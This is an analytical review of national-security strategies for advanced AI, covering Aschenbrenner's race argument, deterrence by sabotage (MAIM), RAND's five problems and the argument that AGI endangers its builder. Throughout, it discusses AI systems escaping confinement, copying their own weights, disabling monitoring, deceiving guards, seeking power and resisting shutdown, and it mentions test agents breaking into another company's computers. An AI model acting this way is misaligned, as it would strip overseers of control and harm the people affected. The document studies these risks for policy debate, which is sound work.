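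Aschenbrenner argues that if somebody is going to build superintelligence soon whatever the United States does, it is better for the builder to have time to spare. He also thinks China might take less care. Someone far more worried about misalignment than he is could accept this argument.

The obvious alternative is an agreement to slow down, which he considers fanciful. Under the arms control of the 1980s, both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government could secure that lead by cheating. Governments that understood AI well enough to worry about its safety would also understand how much they could gain by breaking the agreement.

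Others have kept working on the idea. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by Thomas Larsen and colleagues for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could verify such a deal or whether states would accept the monitoring. They add that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which suggests that a treaty, too, might only delay the problem.

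### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A lead is useful for safety only if it is large enough and lasts until the dangerous moment. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That is hard to reconcile with a comfortable two-year lead, although a gap in test scores is not the same as a lead in months. Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted this, since he warned that Chinese spies could easily steal the leading companies' methods and wanted much tighter security for that reason. Even so, a lead that one theft can wipe out is risky to rely on for safety.

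Nobody knows how long alignment would take. Aschenbrenner uses six months as an example of a pause, but he has no particular evidence that it would be enough. If the work took three years, a country with a two-year lead would have to choose between leaving it unfinished and falling behind.

Someone in power would also have to decide to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone would. They write that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They cite reporting that its dismissals in early 2025 removed most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety. Aschenbrenner himself described a similar reluctance among companies in 2024, writing that no laboratory had shown much willingness to give up anything important for safety.

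Aschenbrenner thinks a government would do better. In *The Project*, he imagines officials in the middle of the intelligence explosion who have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. The safety measurements are ambiguous. Then they learn that China has stolen the American system and is racing ahead with it. His best answer is that the people in charge will need to be serious and competent. That is probably true, but a lead was supposed to let officials be cautious in exactly this situation.

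A rival might also attack before the leader got too far ahead. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States was going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on its own AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. But until then, China's leaders would see an enemy getting closer to being able to disarm them. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", because there would be only a short time to stop the leader before it was too far ahead to catch. The more the United States slowed down for safety, the longer China would have to attack.

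Rendall and colleagues do not think such an attack is certain. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion could frighten a government at least as much as the missiles in Cuba did. They criticise Aschenbrenner's plan because it seems to depend on the United States reaching superintelligence without provoking a war, and then intimidating or overthrowing the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

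They also point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in America. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger when it comes from companies. He argues that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would therefore put superintelligence under the government, which has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders.

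But what he says about employees is also true of soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work of an army, a president who wants to misuse it needs far fewer officers to cooperate. Aligning the systems would make this worse if it meant that they obeyed whoever was in command. It would help only if developers had trained them to respect the law even when the president did not.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

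The best-known official version of the weapon view leaves out alignment. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its annual report to Congress. The chapter's first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would also give what those companies need a "DX" rating, which gives orders priority over others for reasons of national defence.

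Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

Neither the recommendation nor the chapter's key findings mention that people might lose control of AGI. This is odd because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI as a system that is as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most authors would call superintelligence. "Every task" must include finding the holes in a security system and persuading an official to do something unwise. Yet the Commission writes about acquiring such a system much as a navy acquires a ship. It was still using this definition in March 2026, when its *Two Loops*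 (2026) repeated it in a glossary.

The word "control" is common in the chapter's discussion of AI, but it refers to limits on chip exports and to the Chinese Communist Party's efforts to direct research. Safety comes up in a passage on open models, where the Commission reports the view that closed models make it easier to prevent abuse.

The Commission comes closest to discussing AI obedience when it describes Chinese censorship. Chinese regulators require companies to use 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers. Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The government is trying to make AI systems behave as it wishes, which is at least related to the alignment problem. The Commission treats this as a handicap that may make Chinese models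 less capable.

The chapter also cites industry insiders who told the *New York Times* in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba, who put the gap at two years or more. Aschenbrenner considers a two-year lead healthy. The Commission wanted to extend the American lead and did not suggest using any of it for safety. Aschenbrenner might answer that 2024 was too early to slow down, since he would save the lead for the intelligence explosion. But if Congress had set up a programme to race, with no instructions about when to stop, stopping it later would probably be difficult.

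A government could plan for this from the beginning. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and identifies four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. People who want a Manhattan Project for AGI can still ask how to keep the result under control, but the Commission didn't.

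Some opponents of the AI race also leave out misalignment. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, deliberately argues from geopolitics alone. Its reasoning is that Washington has disregarded experts' warnings about misalignment, probably because they have little intuitive appeal to people without a technical background. That may be good tactics, but it means officials hear only arguments about states from both sides, and none about whether the AI itself might be misaligned.

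### How "control" changes its meaning

Aschenbrenner writes about control of AI in three senses. In his writing on alignment, it means getting an AI to do what people want and stay within the limits they set. In his essay on security, it means keeping Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computers can copy and run. In his argument for a government project, it concerns the chain of command and keeping company bosses away from what he compares to the nuclear button. A government would want all three before it relied on such a system, and it is easy to confuse them without noticing.

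*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chains could have Chinese "trojan horses" inside its data centres, and that bringing those supply chains home would take years. This is a reasonable fear for anyone who buys hardware from a rival's factories. But the hidden threat in this warning comes from a foreign government rather than from the AI itself, and the remedy is to change suppliers.

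Some precautions work against both spies and a misaligned system. A data centre with no outside connection makes it harder for spies to get in and for the AI to copy itself to other computers, which Aschenbrenner describes as a model "stealing its own weights". Others, such as background checks on employees and a rule that researchers must work in a secure building, can keep weights away from China but do little about a misaligned system that is already inside. An official who had taken all of these steps could truthfully report that the project was under control, in the sense of being protected from spies, even if the AI was misaligned.

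Tighter secrecy can even make misalignment harder to deal with. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research and encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. A government that thinks mainly about theft may accept those drawbacks.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was largely about control in the sense of command. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. Aschenbrenner had suggested that the Pentagon might deal with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Companies that build bombers do not choose the air force's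 targets, and the Pentagon was asking for roughly the same arrangement with Anthropic.

Most of the argument was about whether the customer or the supplier may decide how to use a piece of property. Whether the property would follow instructions came up mainly in discussion of autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough to run them.

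Unlike a bomber, an AI can refuse orders if its maker trains it to. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude not to help with mass surveillance, and an officer ordered it to help anyway. If Claude refused, the officer would see a faulty instrument, while the company would think its training had worked. The people who build an AI and the people who use it may want different things, so saying that it should obey people doesn't settle what it should do. On the weapon view, the owner's wishes decide. That rule is simple, but it makes an AI's refusal to do something terrible a malfunction.

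### The record of states

The best defence of the weapon view is that states have kept other dangerous technologies under control. Governments have held nuclear weapons since 1945, and no thief, terrorist or mutinous officer has ever set one off. They have done this through ordinary institutions such as vetted crews and civilian command. American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may not legally possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up has comparable institutions, and that AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

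A government could also make all the American laboratories stop at once to work on safety, whereas if one laboratory stops on its own, its competitors can carry on. Aschenbrenner recommends that the government treat the decision to train a more powerful system as seriously as a decision to go to war. He does not promise that the government would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse. That is a reasonable position if the technology is as powerful as he expects.

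This defence is strongest if alignment turns out to be fairly ordinary engineering. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that AI systems often learned what their developers had meant, even where the training had not specified it. If that continues, and if failures appear while they are still easy to fix, the remaining problems will mostly be theft, sabotage and bad orders, all of which states have long experience with.

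The comparison with weapons is weaker if guards also have to worry about the AI itself, since a warhead can't persuade its guards to do anything. Aschenbrenner would require several people to approve any move of a superintelligent system's weights, partly because the AI might trick or persuade a staff member into helping it escape.

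## Strategies that count AI both as a weapon and as something that can escape

Aschenbrenner leaves misalignment for the leading country to solve with the time it gains by racing. Two documents from early 2025 treat misalignment and a rival's superweapon as separate threats to national security. One is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. The other is a list of five hard problems by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organization RAND. Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee that March.

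### Three dangers and a gamble

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish three dangers. If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent superweapons and overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Terrorists could misuse AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. People could also lose control of the AI.

The first and third dangers both come from what the three call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. But superintelligence, it says, "would not be a mere tool". To reach it this way, the leading country would have to give AI systems broad freedom to design their successors, with very little human oversight, and might end up with something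 nobody could control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that some governments would try it anyway, without recommending that they do. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Whether that gamble would be rational depends partly on whether the rival would also hold back, as in a trust dilemma. If the prediction is right, warning a government that its own project might escape will not be enough to stop it, and pressure would have to come from outside that government.

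### Two reasons to sabotage a rival

The outside pressure they propose is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States is about to hand its AI research over to thousands of AI systems, and Chinese analysts do not know whether the Americans will be able to control the result. China will face either a rival with vastly more powerful AI or an AI that no one controls. Either outcome threatens its survival, so it has a reason to disable the project without first working out which is more likely.

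China could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres as a last resort. American leaders who foresaw this would not start the recursion, and Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the threat to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because in both cases the attack comes before the weapon exists. They hope the threat would give states some years to set up something more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also gives both motives for sabotage, and says a standoff of this kind may arise by default.

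An advantage of the argument is that people can accept it even if they disagree about misalignment. An analyst who puts the chance of escape at 5% and one who puts it at 95% will both favour sabotage, as long as they fear American domination about as much as a rogue AI. But this also means the chance of escape makes little difference to what China does. If the United States proved that its system was perfectly obedient, China would still have strong reason to attack the system.

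Because of the risk of losing control, more countries might object to a recursion. America's allies have little reason to fear an American superweapon, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these allies would still have good reason to be alarmed, because an AI that escaped would threaten them too.

It should also affect which kinds of sabotage are useful. In a comment on a critical article, one defender of the proposal argued that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's is what endangers the state, so stealing the rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage too. Theft would narrow the gap, but it would not make the model safer, and it would give a second group of people the chance to lose control of it.

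An older proposal starts from the risk of losing control of AI. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refers to a 2023 *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He argued that its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country that had not joined. Both his plan and MAIM ultimately rely on the threat of force against data centres, but his starts with a ban that the enforcers must also obey, whether or not they have a rival. MIRI notes that MAIM also includes limits on AI development at home, but the threat of sabotage motivates them.

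### When sabotage comes too late

David Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in their essay that most projections are of months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, the inspections their plan calls for would let states agree on an earlier red line (a step that would provoke sabotage). For this to work, the inspections would already have to be in place.

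Sabotage is more urgent if the danger is that an AI will escape. If a data centre holds a superweapon that its owners can control, attacking it late is still worthwhile, at least until the weapon can stop the attack. Once a misaligned system has copied itself elsewhere, destroying the data centre may achieve nothing, and there may be no government in control of the system to threaten. Sabotage can therefore protect against loss of control only if it happens before anyone knows whether control will be lost.

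It is also unclear whether the attack would work. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think modern AI is much more fragile, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be buried easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

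They add that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. If rivals tied their threats to the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, that government might choose safer ones. This is probably the best argument that deterrence could reduce misalignment, because rivals would only need to notice what kind of research is under way, which is much easier than judging an AI system's goals.

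Sabotage could also make a misaligned system harder to recognise. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers, or attack with no identifiable operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can say who is responsible. They may be right about deterrence, but engineers who expect foreign sabotage might blame saboteurs when their own system switches off its monitoring software, and look for an intruder when they should shut the system down.

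### Projects that hide

A government that fears sabotage can protect its project or hide it. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as a real option for the United States, which could harden its data centres, keep rivals uncertain about its progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than deterrence by sabotage without clear red lines.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage without missiles, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. Mazarr recalls that he and two RAND colleagues had warned that states would watch each other with near paranoia in a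 "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Secrecy would also hamper safety research, and a team that expects an attack has a reason to finish quickly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without their proposal. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, so they should talk about red lines, agree on inspections and avoid hardening their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a fight. Hiding and hardening would take time and money away from research, and a state that refused all transparency would confirm its rivals' suspicions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also notes that states could deliberately make their projects easier to see and to sabotage.

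The proposal asks a country to leave its most valuable project open to attack by its main enemy. A leader who thinks mostly about winning will find that hard to accept, even though the race is dangerous anyway.

Inspectors can also learn less about misalignment than about military potential. They can find out where a data centre is, how many chips it has and perhaps whether AI systems are running the research. These facts don't show whether the systems are aligned, and in many cases the developer does not know either.

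### Whether leaders believe the threat

Deterrence works only if decision-makers believe that superintelligence is coming and that it would be dangerous. Like Rendall and colleagues, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would readily attack another nuclear power over what looks like ordinary research, and they think its leaders would have to be very sure of both points. A Chinese leader might also fear the response to a cyberattack, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging one.

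Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that many American analysts already understand the stakes. They assume Chinese analysts do too. They also expect norms to change, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. These points make it plausible that states would prepare sabotage, but they are weaker evidence that a president would order a dangerous attack on the advice of those analysts.

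To fear loss of control, a leader has to accept that superintelligence is possible and also that its builders might not be able to control it. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control for the sake of their own project. They might still sincerely fear the same risk from a rival's project, because they would bear it without getting a chance at enormous power in return.

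Mazarr doubts that a state will ever face a moment when it has to decide whether to strike. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he reports that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. He counts loss of control among a series of separate dangers that will build up as AI improves. Gradual progress and slow adoption are both weak evidence that a loss of control would be gradual, though he may be right about early incidents.

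### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told senators that AGI was plausible and its consequences so profound that the government should plan for it. The five problems are:

- wonder weapons, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back
- systemic shifts in power, which may favour the countries that adopt AGI best
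- nonexperts who use AGI as a "malicious mentor" to build dangerous weapons
- artificial entities, meaning AGI that acts with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage
- instability, as countries race and misjudge one another

The list includes concerns from nearly every view of AI. "Wonder weapons" come from the weapon view, and "systemic shifts" are close to Ding's theory of diffusion. Under "artificial entities", Mitre describes an AGI that is good at programming, breaks out of its confinement and acts across the internet. It might be misaligned, and in the extreme case its goals might give it a reason to resist being turned off.

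Mitre asks the government to understand the AI technology that private companies are building, look for military uses, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. To look for military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, the government would give operators an AI system with enough computing power and the right networks to experiment on.

RAND has since worked on such plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for strong safety cultures and systems that are secure by design. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a US government response.

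### Where the remedies conflict

In a talk that NSI (2025) summarised under the same title, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. Wonder weapons and artificial entities are probably the clearest case, because one system could be both. The wonder weapon in his testimony is extremely good at finding and exploiting holes in computer defences, and an AI would need the same skill to break out of its confinement. A government seeking the weapon would train that skill, connect the system to suitable networks and let operators experiment, while one worried about an artificial entity would limit all three.

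The emergency plans could also conflict. The obvious response is to speed up if China gets ahead and to stop if an American system starts to resist its operators, but both could happen at once. Mitre proposes judging the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy by how it handles the five problems, but he does not say in his testimony which should take priority. A strategy could address each problem sensibly and still leave officials to decide during a crisis whether to speed up or stop.

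Later RAND work tends to favour resilience, which makes the conflict less obvious. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and build in redundancy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. These measures would make a surprise attack less tempting. But computing power that is hard for China to knock out may also be hard for Americans to switch off if a misaligned system is running on it. Mazarr does include alignment and control in his programme, as the last item in a list that begins with protecting critical infrastructure.

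In July, RAND (2026) suggested that damaging AI incidents may never stop, and that a country should therefore judge AI by the benefits that remain after accidents and misuse. Like resilience in general, this approach makes sense only for harm that a country can survive.

### How much of the advice changes

For a country that is behind, the risk of losing control of AI is mainly an extra reason for sabotage it would want to carry out anyway. If alignment were solved and everyone knew it, deterrence by sabotage would look almost the same, because a rival would still fear domination and a recursion would still be the fastest way to achieve it. Most of the motive for sabotage would disappear if the United States and China stayed exactly level and neither feared the other, even if alignment remained unsolved and both could still lose control of what they built.

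Misalignment risk makes more difference to the country in front. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States may not want to give up a bid for dominance, and that hardening its projects would keep a decisive victory possible. American leaders would value that option highly if they were confident of controlling superintelligence, but much less if they believed there was a double-digit chance that the AI would win. In that case, they would find it easier to accept limits that also applied to China.

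*Superintelligence Strategy* gives them this reason but relies mostly on fear of sabotage to persuade them. In Mitre's testimony, the response to loss of control is a contingency plan, while the search for a wonder weapon goes ahead. Neither approach settles what a government should do if it is ahead, no rival is threatening it, and its own engineers are unsure the system will obey.

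## The argument that AGI endangers whoever builds it

On the danger-to-builder view, a government in that position should hold back even if no rival could ever hurt it, because the system it is building might. The argument has four premises:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, will be able to act against its operators.
2. Nobody can yet set its goals reliably.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after a shutdown.
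4. The system can reach its builder's own territory and institutions before anyone else's.

Doubts about the premises compound. If an analyst gives each of the first three a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, then she should put the chance that a powerful system will have both the means and a reason to resist its builder at about one in three. To reach 95%, she would have to be more than 98% sure of each premise.

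### What the weapon view already grants

The weapon view assumes that AGI will be enormously capable. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that can find weak points in Chinese networks can also find them in American ones. Anyone who accepts these estimates must therefore also accept that the system would be able to act against its operators, whether or not they expect it to.

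The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that countries racing to AGI assume, without saying so, that the state which develops it can control it and will gain power from it. He expects AGI to absorb power instead. He worries about the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which only people had in early 2025, and would rather see powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His description of the racing countries fits the Commission well, but not Aschenbrenner, who agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and disagrees mainly about whether a country with a long lead could work it out in time.

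The premise about the builder's own territory combines two scenarios. An early, contained failure would probably hurt the builder most, much as a fire in a munitions factory hurts its owners. A superintelligence that had escaped for good would threaten everybody, and might even favour the builder's enemies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and offer to help them dominate the world. Early failures can also harm outsiders, as when agents that OpenAI was testing in summer 2026 broke into another company's computers.

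### Why it might want power

Suppose a health ministry has an AI whose goal is to shorten hospital waiting lists. More computing power would help it do that, and being switched off would stop it. The same would be true if its goal were to win at chess. Such an AI could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues illustrate this with Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project but bears ants no ill will.

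They also liken this to neorealism, the theory of international relations that states seek power whatever else they want, because no higher authority protects them. They add that states will want AI that serves their own interests, and states and systems that do not pursue power will tend to lose influence to those that do. This could produce a security dilemma between people and machines. People would fear that the AI was about to gain an advantage over them, the AI would expect them to shut it down, and each might attack first even if both would rather cooperate.

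The premise is weaker than it looks, because it is about the whole range of possible goals, and training does not pick from that range at random. A system that wanted only to answer the question it was given would gain very little by seizing a data centre. The argument depends on systems having ambitious, long-term goals, and Shah and colleagues were unsure that training would produce harmful goals of that kind. But governments and companies want agents that can carry out long projects, and it would be surprising if training for such projects never produced long-term goals.

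The economist Joshua Gans raises a different objection. He considers an AI that can become more powerful only by developing another AI. The first AI would then face the same control problem that people face, and the same danger as a builder, since the second might take resources that the first wanted for itself. Under some designs for self-improvement, the first AI would therefore not build the second, although his model also allows for catastrophe.

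*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* grants that a superintelligence might be misaligned and greedy but argues that it would often stop short of taking everything. If there were several superintelligences and people could flee from one to another, the AIs would have to compete for subjects. A single superintelligence would have a stake in what people produced, like an autocrat who taxes his country instead of plundering it. This is a reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would cause human extinction, as long as people can still produce something the AI cannot get more efficiently without them. But a government would lose control to the AI even if people survived.

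### From near-certainty to a reason for caution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the most extreme version of the view. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating for effect. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson quotes the claim in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

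Much of their confidence comes from how little anyone understands the systems. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can say what most of those numbers do. Zweibelson gives the example of a car. If its brakes fail, engineers can find the broken part, but if its AI makes a fatal decision, they cannot identify the numbers responsible.

That is good evidence that nobody can choose a superintelligence's goals. It is weaker evidence that everyone will die, because that also requires nearly all the goals the AI might end up with to be lethal, and the AI to win a conflict with humanity. Their claim is limited to current techniques, so a real advance in alignment would be a reason to revise it.

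Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, from $10 billion up to more than a trillion, but if anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everybody. Nobody knows which rung that is. The analogy explains why sensible people might keep climbing. In the analogy, the lower rungs also give no warning. Proponents of the continuity hypothesis dispute this, since they expect AI systems to misbehave visibly while they are still fairly harmless.

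In this version, the builder is in no more danger than anyone else, because everyone dies at about the same time, including people in countries that never built AGI. It therefore matters little whose territory the system could reach first.

Rendall and colleagues claim much less. They warn that an AI race risks being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI, and they say the last could be far worse than the others. They do not say how likely it is. They cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which concluded that the evidence makes it hard to be certain either that misaligned, power-seeking AI is a major threat to human survival or that it is no threat. They argue that with so much at stake, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if one thinks it is probably not real.

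This claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to make racing look unwise. But people can say the same of any sufficiently terrible possibility, so the argument needs some evidence that the risk is more than a bare possibility. The evidence offered is the survey of AI researchers and examples of current systems that deceive people or break rules to get reward. That seems enough to justify caution, but not to determine how much a government should give up.

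Their version also leads to a policy that conflicts with the weapon view. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so they want countries to share what they learn about alignment, as the United States shared information about nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. But a technique that keeps a Chinese system from escaping may also make it obey Beijing more reliably, so an official who fears Chinese power more than rogue AI would keep the technique secret.

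### Reasoning about something nobody can define

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can reason usefully about superintelligence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. He writes that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more of a placeholder than a definition.

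Fearon compares many arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If someone says that AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system, the country can disconnect the system from outside networks. But someone can then say that AGI could get around this by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run the system. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, or whether nuclear weapons would even be among the top five problems by then. He says that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI immediately, everywhere.

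He would rather start with what AGI could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss. It could not reliably forecast a war between the United States and China, because too much would depend on details it could not know. Building even a brilliantly designed weapon would still take factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

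Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They are right, but this only removes a reason for dismissing the danger. Many things that are hard to conceive of are also very unlikely, so the case still depends on the premises about goals and power.

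They may also have read more into Fearon than he meant. His chapter is about whether AGI would let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons, and he says he has no considered views on AI that acts with its own agency. His limits on what AGI could do are more useful against the weapon view than against the danger-to-builder view. For example, disconnecting a command system protects it from a rival's AI, but not from an AI that the country's own officials have installed in it. A misaligned system also would not have to predict a coin toss if its operators had already given it the passwords. Fearon thinks that even if somebody believed AGI would have godlike powers, it would make little sense to race for them, because no safeguard would be good enough for people to trust even their own government.

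The philosopher David Thorstad argues against a narrower idea, that AI will improve itself so fast that it soon leaves people far behind. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025), he says this idea relies on implausible assumptions about growth, since good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances and a single slow step can hold up all the others. Rendall and colleagues say the paper may be among the strongest arguments on that side. Many researchers would disagree. In the 2023 survey, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

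The four premises do not include rapid self-improvement, and a system that took twenty years to become dangerous could still have goals that nobody chose. But if Thorstad is right, its builder would have many more chances to notice them, and the claim that doom is nearly certain would be much harder to defend. The modest version of the argument is weakened less, because people may waste the extra time. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success with alignment would make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence could never fail.

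### Constitutions for something like a god

*Why Isonomia Quarterly?* (Christensen, 2024) describes Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's essay in that journal as an account of how constitutional republicanism can help with the problem of superintelligence. Deudney's earlier book, *Bounding Power*, argues that people should fear both anarchy and unchecked hierarchy, and that republics exist to avoid both. On that view, a superintelligence that nobody could check would be dangerous for the same reason as an emperor, whatever its goals.

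Dividing power so that no one holds it unchecked is an old method. Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, traces it to Polybius, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others, and that the virtue of Romans was not enough. The method suits the view that AGI endangers whoever builds it, because dividing power does not require anyone to know a new ruler's goals.

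However, the Roman senate could check a consul because consuls were not much cleverer than senators. Deudney and Singh write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If they are right, a court order will not restrain it. Constitutional limits would have to work earlier, by stopping any one company, agency or president from deciding alone to build or release such a system. They could also keep several weaker systems under separate control, so that none could overpower the rest. Either approach would be slow, and a government that believes it is in a race will be tempted to declare an emergency and skip the procedure.

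### A weapon framing with the target changed?

In an article published by Marine Corps University Press in February 2026, Zweibelson argues that soldiers and officials should stop treating AGI as an extension of earlier arms races. Nuclear weapons "do as they are told", he writes, while AGI could turn against its operators in ways they might not detect. He thinks the usual theories of war, in which states use force to change one another's will, would not help against it. He proposes replacing them with "techno-eschatology", a philosophy of war that treats AGI as possibly humanity's last conflict.

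Yet Zweibelson also calls AGI the greatest weapon system people will ever create, and he wants the "Free World" to win the race for it. He recommends sanctions, controls on chip exports and stronger security for AI companies. Like Aschenbrenner, he hopes for a lead of a year or two. He accepts that AGI might turn on its builder, but most of his advice is about getting it before China does.

He opens with a story that shows the problem better than his recommendations do. In 2030 an American AGI begs for access to every defence system, saying that only AGI can stop a Chinese attack. The Americans accept the argument for racing and give up control to it that May. Within 12 hours, China's AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. Neither has directly harmed anyone, but people are left living as they did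 in the seventeenth century.

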